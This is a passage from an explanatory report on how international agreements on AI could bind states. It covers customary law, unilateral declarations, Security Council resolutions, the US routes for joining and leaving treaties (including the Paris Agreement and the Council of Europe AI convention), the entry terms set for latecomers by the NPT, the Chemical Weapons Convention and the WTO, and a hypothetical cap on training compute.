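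Which states are missing matters more than how many agree. The General Assembly's large majority in 2025 for human control of nuclear command is weak evidence of an emerging custom, because the United States, Russia, Britain and France, which opposed the resolution, are among the few states that have nuclear command systems. Their votes may also help establish them as persistent objectors. Kratsios's rejection of "global governance of AI" would probably count for less, because he was objecting to institutions in general and not to a particular rule.

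Customary international law can form quickly when the leading powers want it. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, states accepted within a few years that satellites could orbit over their territory without permission. The two countries able to launch satellites were both doing so and had no reason to object. A customary rule restricting AI would have to form differently, because the leading powers would be accepting limits on what they can do.

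Fast technical change makes precise rules poor candidates for customary law, which can bind states that never joined a treaty. Suppose a treaty required independent tests for every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less, governments would revise the threshold before state practice had settled around it. A general duty to assess serious risks before release could last longer, but governments could interpret it to fit almost anything they were already doing.

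The most plausible way for an agreement to bind a state that never joined resembles Mathlouthi's argument about pollution. Customary international law already requires states to take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not cause serious damage in other countries. An arbitration tribunal applied an early version of this duty in 1941, when it held Canada responsible for damage to land in the United States caused by fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia. If an AI system in one country caused severe damage in another, the victim could cite widely accepted testing standards as evidence of what reasonable care required, even if the first country had never endorsed them. No court has decided such a case involving AI, and the victim would have to prove what caused the damage.

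### Promises made in public

Proof of damage was also a problem in the case that best shows how a government can bind itself without a treaty. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France had never joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits such tests. *Word Made Law*, a commentary in the *American Journal of International Law*, suggested that the judges might well have found that the treaty created no duty for non-signatories, and that they might also have found too little evidence of injury attributable to France alone.

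In *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), the International Court of Justice never had to decide whether France's atmospheric nuclear tests were lawful. During 1974 the French president and his ministers had said publicly that the tests would end after that year's series. The judges held that public declarations "may have the effect of creating legal obligations" when the state intends to be bound, even if no other government accepts the promise or gives anything in return. According to *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v France)*, the Court found that France had undertaken to hold no more such tests, so the dispute had disappeared. The judges also held that France could not reconsider its promise arbitrarily.

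This is attractive for AI because a US president could bind the country in international law without the Senate, and a successor could not simply drop the promise as he could a political declaration. But the promise covers only what the government said. France went on testing nuclear weapons underground, and when New Zealand tried to reopen its case in 1995, the Court refused because its earlier judgment covered only atmospheric tests. Similarly, a government that pledged not to release one class of AI model could still use that class internally.

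Recent statements on AI fall well short of the French ones. The measures in the New Delhi Declaration are voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with an intention to be bound. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was more specific, but it expressed a shared view without clearly committing either country to do anything. Government lawyers know the *Nuclear Tests* judgment and can advise leaders to avoid words that might accidentally create a duty.

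### Resolutions of the Security Council

The Security Council can bind states to rules they never agreed to, because every UN member accepted a duty to carry out the Council's decisions when it joined. The Council usually uses this power to deal with a particular country or conflict, but in 2004 it made general law. Resolution 1540 requires all states to adopt and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. It applies to India, Pakistan and Israel, although none of them has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

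A similar resolution on AI could require every state to criminalise helping terrorists build weapons with AI, or to secure the most dangerous models against theft. Governments could agree on such duties more easily than on limits to their own AI programmes, because the duties, like those in Resolution 1540, would be aimed at non-state actors. The Council can also act within weeks and amend its rules when the technology changes.

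But a resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The Council can therefore impose AI rules on an absent middle power, but the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI, can each block them. After Kratsios's warning to the Council, an American veto of any broad scheme looks likely. States outside the Council could also object, as some did over Resolution 1540, that fifteen governments were writing law for everyone else.

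If a great power did vote in favour, a resolution would bind it more firmly than most treaties could. An American president can instruct his ambassador to vote for a resolution without asking the Senate, although Congress would probably have to pass a statute before American courts could enforce new duties on companies. A resolution with no expiry date has no withdrawal clause either, so a later president who disliked it would need the Council to repeal it, and China or Russia could veto that.

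## If the United States signs late, what has it promised, and for how long?

Outside the Security Council, a president can bring the United States into an AI accord in four ways. American law uses the word "treaty" more narrowly than international law does, applying it only to agreements that two thirds of the senators present have approved. *International Agreements and U.S. Law* (Kirgis, 1997) describes this difference as a common source of confusion. Other governments can mostly ignore it, because every route except a political commitment binds the United States in international law.

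| Route | Who must agree | What American courts enforce | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate-approved treaty | President and two thirds of the senators present | Self-executing provisions; the rest only through a statute | Probably the president alone; Congress can override it at home |
| Congressional-executive agreement | President and a majority in both houses | Mainly the statute that approves it or carries it out | Congress can repeal the statute; the president's power to leave is less settled |
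| Sole executive agreement | President | Some agreements within the president's own powers | Any later president |
| Political commitment | President or an official | Nothing | Any later president, at once |

### Who has to agree, and what the courts enforce

A Senate-approved treaty is the most demanding way to join, yet it may do little in an American court without a statute, as *Medellín v. Texas* shows. Texas authorities had not told José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row, that he could contact his consulate, as a Senate-approved treaty required. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had failed in this duty to 51 Mexicans and owed them a review of their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. The Texas courts refused, and in 2008 the Supreme Court sided with them, six to three. The majority accepted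 that the United States had an international obligation, but held that neither the ruling nor the president's order was law that a Texas court had to apply. Congress could have changed that by passing a statute, but it did not, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

An international AI agency that ordered an American company to withdraw a dangerous model would probably meet the same obstacle. The Senate can also settle in advance whether a treaty is self-executing. When it consented to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it declared that the covenant's substantive articles were not.

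Congress can override a treaty in domestic law without the United States withdrawing from it. In *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), the Supreme Court held that when a statute and a self-executing treaty conflict, the later one prevails. Judges try to read the statute in a way that avoids the conflict. If they can't, they apply the later statute, and the United States is in breach of its duty to other countries. A law that barred federal agencies from restricting AI models would therefore cancel much of the domestic effect of an earlier AI treaty, and the United States would not have to notify anyone.

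The Constitution sets out no procedure for the United States to leave a treaty. In December 1978 President Jimmy Carter gave notice that he was ending a Senate-approved defence treaty with Taiwan, and Senator Barry Goldwater sued him. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case. Only four of the nine justices reasoned that this was a political question which courts could not resolve, although the law professor Michael Gerrard, in Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate*, summarises the outcome that way. A fifth justice, Lewis Powell, thought the case premature because Congress had not formally challenged the president, which suggests that courts might rule on a clear conflict between the two.

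The mainstream view, according to Just Security, is that a president may withdraw from a Senate-approved treaty if international law allows it and neither the Senate's resolution of consent nor a statute has limited withdrawal. *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations* notes that Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, argued in 2018 that a president has no authority to leave any international agreement unilaterally. Presidents have repeatedly left treaties, and no court has stopped them. In December 2023, Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Supporters of an AI treaty could ask the Senate for a similar condition, although no court has tested the NATO law.

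A congressional-executive agreement needs only ordinary majorities, but in both houses. Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement this way in 1993, by 234 votes to 200 in the House and 61 to 38 in the Senate, too few senators for a treaty. Special rules guaranteed that agreement a vote with limited debate and no amendments, whereas an ordinary bill usually needs 60 senators to end debate. An AI accord without such rules would therefore need almost as much Senate support as a treaty, plus a House majority. The advantage is that Congress approves the accord and passes the necessary domestic law at the same time. If a later president left the accord, that law would normally stay in force, unless Congress had tied it to membership.

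A president can make a sole executive agreement without asking Congress. Carter made one with Iran in January 1981 to free American hostages, and it required the United States to end Americans' lawsuits against Iran. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed the government to suspend those claims, partly because Congress had long tolerated such settlements. Sole executive agreements can also displace state law, but they do not give a president a general power to legislate, and lower courts have refused to let them override existing statutes. On AI, a president could probably promise how the armed forces would use the technology, because he commands them, but he could not create a licensing system for private developers unless Congress had already given him the power.

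A political commitment can end faster than any other kind. In May 2018 Trump abandoned the Iran nuclear deal by announcing his decision, with no notice period. Such a commitment can still matter a great deal while a government supports it. Ending one can also have large effects, as when the American withdrawal brought back sanctions that affected companies around the world.

### After signature and before ratification

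A president can also sign a treaty and leave ratification until later, or to a successor. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, the signatory then has a limited duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose "until it shall have made its intention clear not to become a party". A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided the wait is not unduly long.

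A signatory has to avoid acts that would make the treaty pointless by the time it took effect, but it does not have to apply the treaty early. Suppose governments signed an AI treaty that froze each country's largest computing clusters at their present size. A signatory that doubled its clusters before ratifying would probably violate Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, because the freeze would no longer preserve the balance the others had accepted. Failing to appoint inspectors would not violate it.

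The duty ends when the state makes clear that it will not ratify. No special form or notice period applies. President Bill Clinton signed the statute of the International Criminal Court on 31 December 2000, the last day states could sign. On 6 May 2002 John Bolton, then an under-secretary of state, wrote to the UN Secretary-General that the United States did not intend to become a party and so had "no legal obligations arising from its signature". Journalists called this "unsigning", but the UN still lists the United States as a signatory, with a note about the letter. Washington's later campaign against the court was a separate choice. The Trump administration sent a similar letter in 2019 about the Arms Trade Treaty, which the United States had signed in 2013.

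The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, so Article 18 binds it only as customary law. Bolton's letter suggests that American lawyers took the duty seriously enough to want to be released from it. The letter also shows that one official can end the duty in a few sentences. Nothing in the law of treaties prevents a later government from ratifying after all.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

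The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In October the Dutch Treaty Database still listed only the EU's ratification and no declaration by the United States.

Under Article 30, the convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait that begins with the fifth ratification. If four more signatories ratified on 15 January 2027, it would enter into force on 1 May. At least three of the five must be members of the Council of Europe. An American ratification would count towards the five but not the three, so the United States cannot bring the convention into force by itself or block it by staying out.

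Parties would have to apply the convention to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, Article 3 lets each government either apply the convention's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures", and the government must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. Norway chose to apply the principles directly, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. The United States has not yet chosen, so its signature leaves open what the convention would mean for the American companies that build most of the leading models.

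The exemptions matter even more for frontier AI. The convention does not cover matters of national defence. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A party also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, which Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls a blanket exemption. The final text does make this exemption conditional on respect for applicable international law, including human rights law, and the state's democratic institutions. However, that law binds the state anyway, and parties that disagree about the exemption need only negotiate or use another peaceful means of their choice. A government could thus ratify without changing how its intelligence agencies use AI. Hoxtell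 (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for national security and most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect.

The American signature therefore obliges Washington to do very little today. The convention's stated aim is to keep the use and development of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and a signatory would have to do something drastic to defeat it. For example, Trump almost certainly did not violate Article 18 when he revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, but the convention requires no particular safeguard. Parties must "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, and existing laws can be enough according to the Council of Europe's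 explanatory report (2024), which is a guide to the text and not an authoritative interpretation. Portfolio describes signature as more than a political gesture, but for the United States it is only slightly more.

Washington has not announced that it will refuse to ratify. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies, listed in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The AI convention is not on the list, but that is weak evidence of support, because the review behind the order covered treaties to which the United States was a party, and it is not a party to this one. The list does include the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, and Trump wrote in the order that his review was continuing.

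Ratification would require the United States to report on its implementation within two years, set up or designate independent oversight bodies and help pay for the conference of parties that supervises the convention. Portfolio suggests that governments are cautious partly because this conference could, over time, develop shared expectations of what the convention's broad wording requires. The Senate, which has usually attached reservations to human rights treaties, would also object that the convention allows only one. That reservation, for federal states, lets the national government accept duties consistent with the federal division of powers and merely encourage states to act on matters within their own authority.

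A future president might try to join the convention without the Senate's consent. The convention permits "acceptance" as well as ratification, and a president could argue that existing American law already meets its requirements. The explanatory report would support that argument, since it states that the convention is not intended to create new human rights obligations. Opponents could answer that the major human rights treaties the United States has joined, including the Genocide Convention, went through the Senate. Even if the president prevailed, a successor could give notice of withdrawal at any time, and it would take effect within four months.

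### In and out of the Paris Agreement

The United States has already joined one major treaty by presidential signature, the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which nearly every country submits a national climate plan and reports on its progress. Lawfare's *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (2026) classifies the agreement as a sole executive agreement, though other lawyers think it also rests on existing statutes and on the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved. In the last hours of the conference, American negotiators insisted that rich countries "should", not "shall", set economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, so that the targets would not be a legal duty and the president could join without the Senate's consent.

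President Barack Obama accepted the Paris Agreement on 3 September 2016, and it took effect for the United States on 4 November, four days before Trump won the presidential election. Under Article 28, a party can give notice of withdrawal only three years after the agreement takes effect for it, and withdrawal takes another year. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave. In August his government told the UN that it would do so as soon as it was eligible, according to World Nuclear News' *USA formally withdraws from Paris Agreement*. It gave notice on 4 November 2019, the first possible day. The United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost, according to the treaty records of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

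Biden reversed the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on his first day in office. In the single sentence of the White House's *Paris Climate Agreement* (2021), he accepted the agreement "and every article and clause thereof". The United States became a party again on 19 February 2021, after 107 days outside. Trump gave notice for the second time on 27 January 2025. The three-year ban on giving notice had expired by then, so only the one-year notice period applied. The exit took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' formal notification to the other parties, *United States of America* (2025).

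Obama joined at the end of his presidency, so the lock-in period kept the United States in for almost all of Trump's first term. Biden joined at the start of his, and the period expired before he left office. A president who wants an AI accord to bind a hostile successor would therefore do better to join late in the term, if the accord has a similar lock-in period.

The Paris Agreement's limits on withdrawal kept the United States in the treaty but did not stop it from changing its climate policy. Trump said in 2017 that he would stop carrying out the agreement, and in 2019, while the country was still a party, his administration replaced Obama's main rule on power plant emissions. Because the American target was not legally binding, abandoning it did not break a binding promise to cut emissions. An AI accord that let each government choose its own non-binding safety targets would allow the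 same retreat.

In January 2026, Trump went further than leaving the Paris Agreement and ordered withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention itself, which the Senate had consented to unanimously. Just Security pointed out that the order defined withdrawal from UN bodies as "ceasing participation in or funding to" them, which is not necessarily a formal exit. The government settled that question by giving notice on 27 February. The withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), and until then the United States remains a party. Lawfare notes that no other country has ever left the convention.

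This exit could be harder to reverse than the others. Only parties to the 1992 convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention before repeating Biden's return to the agreement. The law professor Jean Galbraith has argued that the Senate's original consent survives a withdrawal and that a later president could rely on it. If she is right, the United States could be a party again 90 days after formally rejoining, according to *Quitting and Rejoining Global Climate Agreements*, published by NRDC, an environmental group that favours returning. The opposing view is that the Senate consented to only one ratification in 1992, and that the withdrawal used up that consent. Gerrard expects that courts might treat rejoining as a political question if they treat leaving as one, which would favour whichever president acted last.

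Some in Congress want to close this route. The Congress Docket's *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026) describes a Senate bill, introduced three weeks after Trump's order, that would require the Senate's consent to enter or re-enter any international climate agreement. The tracker recorded no action after the bill was referred to the Foreign Relations Committee. If it became law, a president could still withdraw the country alone, but rejoining would require 67 votes if all 100 senators voted.

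### How much notice a state must give

Exit clauses vary widely, and the AI convention has one of the weakest.

| Treaty | Earliest notice | Notice period | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | Any time | Three to four months | No |
| Paris Agreement | After three years as a party | One year | No |
| UN climate convention | After three years as a party | One year | No |
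| European convention against torture | Any time | About one year | No |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Any time | Three months | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any time | 90 days | Yes |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (ended 2002) | Any time | Six months | Yes |

Arms treaties tend to have shorter notice periods than climate treaties because governments want to be able to react quickly to a threat. But a country that withdraws from an arms treaty must say which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. No outside body has to accept the explanation, so the constraint is mainly political. The AI convention has the short notice period of an arms treaty but lets members leave without giving a reason, as climate treaties do. If a future president ratified it and the successor gave notice on 20 January 2029, the United States would be out on 1 May.

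Negotiators of a treaty on frontier AI would find it hard to choose a notice period for withdrawal. Three months could be less time than a company needs to train and test a large model, so a government could give notice and be free of the rules before the model was ready. A year would give the other parties time to respond, but great powers might refuse to join because a year is a long time in AI. One compromise would be a short notice period with inspections starting as soon as a state gives notice, though a departing state would have little reason to cooperate.

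China and Russia also have formal treaty procedures. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify or leave important treaties, and the State Council, the cabinet, approves lesser agreements. The Standing Committee approved the Paris Agreement on 3 September 2016, the same day Obama accepted it. The committee works under the Communist Party's leadership, so its vote is no obstacle to a treaty the leadership wants.

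In Russia, parliament ratifies major treaties by passing a federal law, and leaving one takes another law. Russia left the European convention against torture this way. President Vladimir Putin signed the law, Russia gave notice on 30 October 2025, and the exit took effect on 1 November 2026, according to Life.ru's *Россия окончательно денонсировала Европейскую конвенцию против пыток* (2026). Even as a member, Russia let the convention's inspectors publish only four reports, though they visited 30 times between 1998 and 2021.

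The Russian government can accept less important agreements by decree. It did so in November 2026 with the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July and which 38 states have signed up to, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). The agreement is also a treaty, but it sets up an organisation to share technology and align national strategies and does not regulate AI developers.

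Neither country has had the regular changes of governing party that took the United States in and out of the Paris Agreement, so their treaty membership may be steadier. But steady membership is weak evidence of compliance, which is harder to check where courts, parliament and the press are not independent of the government.

### Is a presidential signature worth having?

Other governments have good reason to discount an American signature on an AI accord. Presidents changed the country's position on the Paris Agreement four times in less than ten years, without a vote in Congress on any change. Joining required little of Obama and Biden, because the agreement contained no binding target, and Trump faced no formal penalty for leaving. On this argument, a late American signature is a promise that lasts until the other party wins the White House, and other governments may have weakened the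 text to get it.

Going through the Senate solves only part of this problem. The two-thirds requirement makes a treaty much harder to join but apparently not much harder to leave, as the US withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention shows. A two-thirds vote is evidence of support in both parties, which may matter more than the treaty's legal form. The Senate approved the climate convention unanimously, but that vote was 33 years old when Trump decided to withdraw.

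The best reply to the sceptics is that a signature can lead to measures a later president cannot easily reverse, such as domestic legislation. In December 2020 Congress passed a law to cut American production and imports of hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, by 85 per cent over 15 years. The Senate did not consent to the Kigali Amendment, the 2016 international agreement that requires such cuts, until 2022, when it voted 69 to 27 in favour. If a president took the country out of the amendment, the law would still require the reductions. The Environmental Protection Agency proposed in 2025 to relax some of its rules on these gases, but it cannot change the schedule in the law.

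Investment helped this law pass and has helped it last. American chemical companies had developed substitutes and lobbied for the rules to create a market for them. Once factories have switched, returning to the old gases would waste money already spent, whatever happens to the treaty.

Legislation is not permanent either. In 2022 Congress passed large clean energy subsidies on a party-line vote, which helped the United States towards its Paris target. Three years later a Republican Congress cut many of them back by an equally partisan vote, although companies had already planned factories around them, many in Republican districts. The refrigerant law had support in both parties and an industry that profited from the restriction itself. The subsidies had beneficiaries too, but they lacked support in both parties and were paid for from the federal budget.

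Rules on AI could resemble either case. A law requiring independent tests before release would create testing firms, in-house safety teams and procedures that the largest developers could afford more easily than smaller rivals. Those developers might come to prefer the law to a patchwork of state rules, and lobby to keep it even after a president had left the accord it implemented. A cap on the computing power used for training would instead leave companies that had already built large data centres with idle equipment, and they would have a reason to ask the next president to end the cap for as long as it lasted.

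## On what terms does a latecomer enter?

A U.S. president who joined a compute cap late would meet immediate resistance, because American companies would already have built past the cap. The accord's entry terms would determine how much those companies had to give up. Some terms let a latecomer keep what it built while outside, which rewards delay. Others punish delay by making the latecomer surrender those gains or accept duties the founders did not have, but they can also give a holdout a reason never to join.

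General treaty law favours the latecomer. Treaties do not normally cover acts completed before a state joins, so a state that joins three years late is usually not accountable under the treaty for what it did in those years. It also ordinarily enters with the same rights as a founder, including a vote. Negotiators who want different terms have to write them into the treaty.

### Reservations

A reservation is a statement by which a joining state excludes or changes the effect of a provision for itself. A state can make one only when it signs or consents to the treaty, so entry is its main chance to adjust the terms on its own. The Vienna Convention allows reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they are incompatible with its object and purpose. Other parties can object, but by default a party that stays silent for a year has accepted the reservation. An objection does not stop the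 treaty from taking effect between the two states unless the objecting state clearly says it should.

When the United States joined the Genocide Convention in 1988, it entered a reservation requiring its specific consent before another state could use the treaty to sue it at the International Court of Justice. Yugoslavia sued it under the treaty in 1999 over NATO's bombing campaign, and the Court dropped the case against the United States within weeks because of the reservation.

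The UN's 1961 drug convention required Bolivia to end the chewing of coca leaf, a traditional practice in the Andes. Bolivia withdrew with effect from January 2012 so that it could rejoin with a reservation allowing the practice at home, which it did a year later. A third of the parties could have blocked the reservation by objecting, but only 15 objected. An American government could similarly join an AI accord late and exempt its military models, if the accord allowed reservations.

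The Chemical Weapons Convention bars states from making reservations to its articles, and allows reservations to its annexes only if they are compatible with the convention's object and purpose, according to *Article XXII* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The US Senate consented to the convention on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. In 1998, Congress wrote an exemption into American law that lets the president refuse any inspection he determines may threaten national security, as printed in govinfo's *Title 22*.

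While Congress was still debating that power, the arms control analyst Amy Smithson argued in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that it contradicted the duty to accept short-notice inspections of any suspected site. She also criticised the Senate for barring inspectors from taking samples out of the country, and predicted that other governments would copy the American exemptions. It is hard to test whether they would copy the power to refuse inspections, because no party requested one of these "challenge" inspections in the convention's first 25 years. A refusal would still break international law, but if the president kept inspectors out of an American data centre, they would have only a legal complaint.

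### A cut-off date for nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons while they negotiate towards disarmament, and requires all other members never to acquire any. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (reprinted in Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1969). The five countries that qualified were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

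France and China stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than two decades and acceded in 1992. They entered as recognised nuclear powers and did not have to give up any warheads, although both had tested many weapons since 1968. They also gained a veto over amendments, which need the approval of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty. They lost very little under the treaty's terms by waiting, because their status depended on having tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 and could not be affected by anything they did later.

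South Africa could not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a nuclear-weapon state, because the treaty reserves that status for countries that tested a device before 1967. It built six bombs, mostly in the 1980s, and dismantled them before it joined in July 1991 as a non-nuclear state. An open test would not have changed its status. India also missed the cutoff, testing its first device in 1974, and has never joined. The treaty offers no intermediate status to states that armed too late, so they must disarm or stay out.

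The strict terms probably did not persuade South Africa to disarm. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and the government wanted to end its isolation. The case is more useful for showing what inspectors can check. South Africa declared its nuclear material when it joined, but President F. W. de Klerk did not reveal until March 1993 that the country had built and dismantled bombs. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency used the enrichment plant's operating records to estimate how much bomb-grade uranium it could have made, and found the estimate consistent with the declared stock. They could do this because uranium is a physical material, the plant had kept records and the government cooperated.

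The cut-off date was already 18 months in the past when the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so no government could rush a test to qualify. An AI accord that announced a future cut-off would encourage companies to train their largest models just before it.

### A destruction schedule for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to states that already had chemical weapons and states that did not, and all must destroy any stocks they hold. *Article IV*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, required parties to finish within ten years of the convention taking effect in April 1997. This deadline applied regardless of when a state joined, so one that joined in 2005 had only two years.

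A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention after its ten-year destruction period must destroy its weapons "as soon as possible", and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council sets the order of destruction and the inspection procedures. The state must give inspectors access to its stocks immediately after declaring them, and normally pays for both the destruction and the inspections. Its initial declaration must also cover large transfers of chemical weapons to or from other countries since 1946, according to the OPCW's *A. Declarations*.

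Syria acceded to the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, weeks after a chemical attack near Damascus that American intelligence said killed more than 1,000 people. It joined under Russian and American pressure and to avert air strikes, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. Its membership formally began on 14 October, but it agreed to apply the convention immediately.

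The Executive Council set Syria's terms on 27 September, in OPCW's *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013). Syria had seven days to give details of its weapons and their locations, and thirty days to submit a full declaration. It had to destroy its production equipment by 1 November and eliminate everything else by the middle of 2014. Inspectors could enter any site in Syria immediately. If the OPCW's director-general reported a delay, the Executive Council would meet within 24 hours and consider going to the UN Security Council. The Security Council also endorsed the plan on 27 September and threatened Syria with enforcement measures if it did not comply (UN Security Council (2013)).

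Founding members had much more time than Syria, partly because their stockpiles were larger. Russia finished destroying its stocks in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both after the last extended deadline of 2012. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, while Smithson put the American stockpile at more than 29,000 tonnes and Russia's at 40,000. Other countries also helped Syria by removing its chemicals and destroying them abroad.

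The schedule worked for the weapons Syria admitted having. By March 2026 inspectors had verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities and all the chemicals removed in 2014, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). But the declaration was false. Syria had listed 26 sites, and the OPCW had information that more than 100 others might have been involved in its chemical weapons programme. Inspectors had resolved only seven of the 26 problems they had found in the declaration since 2014. President Bashar al-Assad's forces kept using chemical weapons, and in 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights.

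Inspectors had a right to enter any site but could not overcome "more than 11 years of obstruction" (OPCW, *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025)). This changed only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Inspectors found dozens of hidden bombs and rockets in spring 2026 (AP (2026)), and in June the new government added a production facility, two storage sites and munitions to Syria's declaration. The Council restored Syria's voting rights in July (Newsday (2026)).

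The Syrian terms are a poor guide to what a great power would accept. Assad was facing air strikes, and no coalition could threaten the United States or China in this way to make it join an AI accord. The Executive Council also stated that its decision set no precedent.

### China's price for joining the WTO

Each applicant to the World Trade Organization (WTO) negotiates its own terms of entry with the existing members. Any member can ask for concessions, and the applicant must extend to all members whatever it grants to one.

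China was a founding member of the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), but the Nationalist government withdrew in 1950 after losing the mainland. Beijing asked to resume membership on 10 July 1986 and was still negotiating when the WTO replaced the GATT in 1995 with wider rules, including on services and intellectual property. China had to apply again that December, and the delay meant it had to make commitments on these subjects too. Ministers approved its entry on 10 November 2001, in the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001), more than 15 years after its first request.

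China also accepted duties that founding members did not have. For 15 years, other members could use prices from third countries to judge whether Chinese exporters were selling at unfairly low prices, which made it easier to impose extra tariffs. For 12 years, they could restrict a surge of imports from China alone, under looser conditions than the normal rules set. President Barack Obama used this power against Chinese tyres in 2009, with a tariff that began at 35 per cent. China complained to the WTO and lost. Charnovitz and Hoekman (2013) note that this was the first successful use of an accession protocol as a defence and the first case that China lost as a complainant.

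Some of the extra obligations have no end date. Most WTO members may tax their exports, but China promised to give up nearly all such taxes. When it taxed exports of rare earths (metals used in electronics and magnets), it lost a WTO case in 2014 and could not rely on the usual environmental exception.

China accepted these terms because it badly wanted secure access to foreign markets, and members could make it wait. But in January 2018 the US Trade Representative's office told Congress that the United States had erred in supporting China's entry on terms that failed to open China's economy. An AI accord would have less to offer a great power that led in AI, and its members might need that power more than it needed them. Members of the law of the sea convention were in that position in 1994, and they rewrote the mining rules to suit the United States.

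### A compute cap joined three years late

Suppose an AI treaty takes effect on 1 January 2028. It caps the compute a company may use to train one model at the level of the largest training run so far, counted here as 1 unit. The United States joins on 1 January 2031. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest American model would have used 5 units by the start of 2029, 25 by 2030 and 125 on the day the United States joined.

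Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval is four- to sixfold growth a year, which would give between 64 and 216 units rather than exactly 125. Growth may also slow, because training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, annual growth would be about 3.6-fold and the result about 46 units. If the leading companies' training could grow only as fast as the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, which is now growing 2.5-fold a year, the result would be about 16 units. Even then, the United States would be far above the cap.

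The table shows, in units, the largest model that American companies could lawfully use at the start of each year under three entry rules. The figures for the third rule are based on the assumption that the limit falls fivefold each year.

| Entry rule | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 | 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap applies only from the date of joining | 125 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| Fixed 2028 cut-off | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
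| Declared stock with a phase-down | 125 | 25 | 5 | 1 |

**Cap from the date of joining.** The Vienna Convention's default would produce roughly this result for a treaty that limits only training. American companies could train nothing new above 1 unit, but they could keep their 125-unit models, while companies in the founding countries had stopped at 1. Each year outside would multiply the American lead by five, and joining would preserve that lead. A president might find such terms very attractive, but the founders would have little reason to offer them. Companies would also hurry to finish a last large model before the accession date. They could use their old models to train smaller ones, which would gain some of the same abilities without exceeding the cap.

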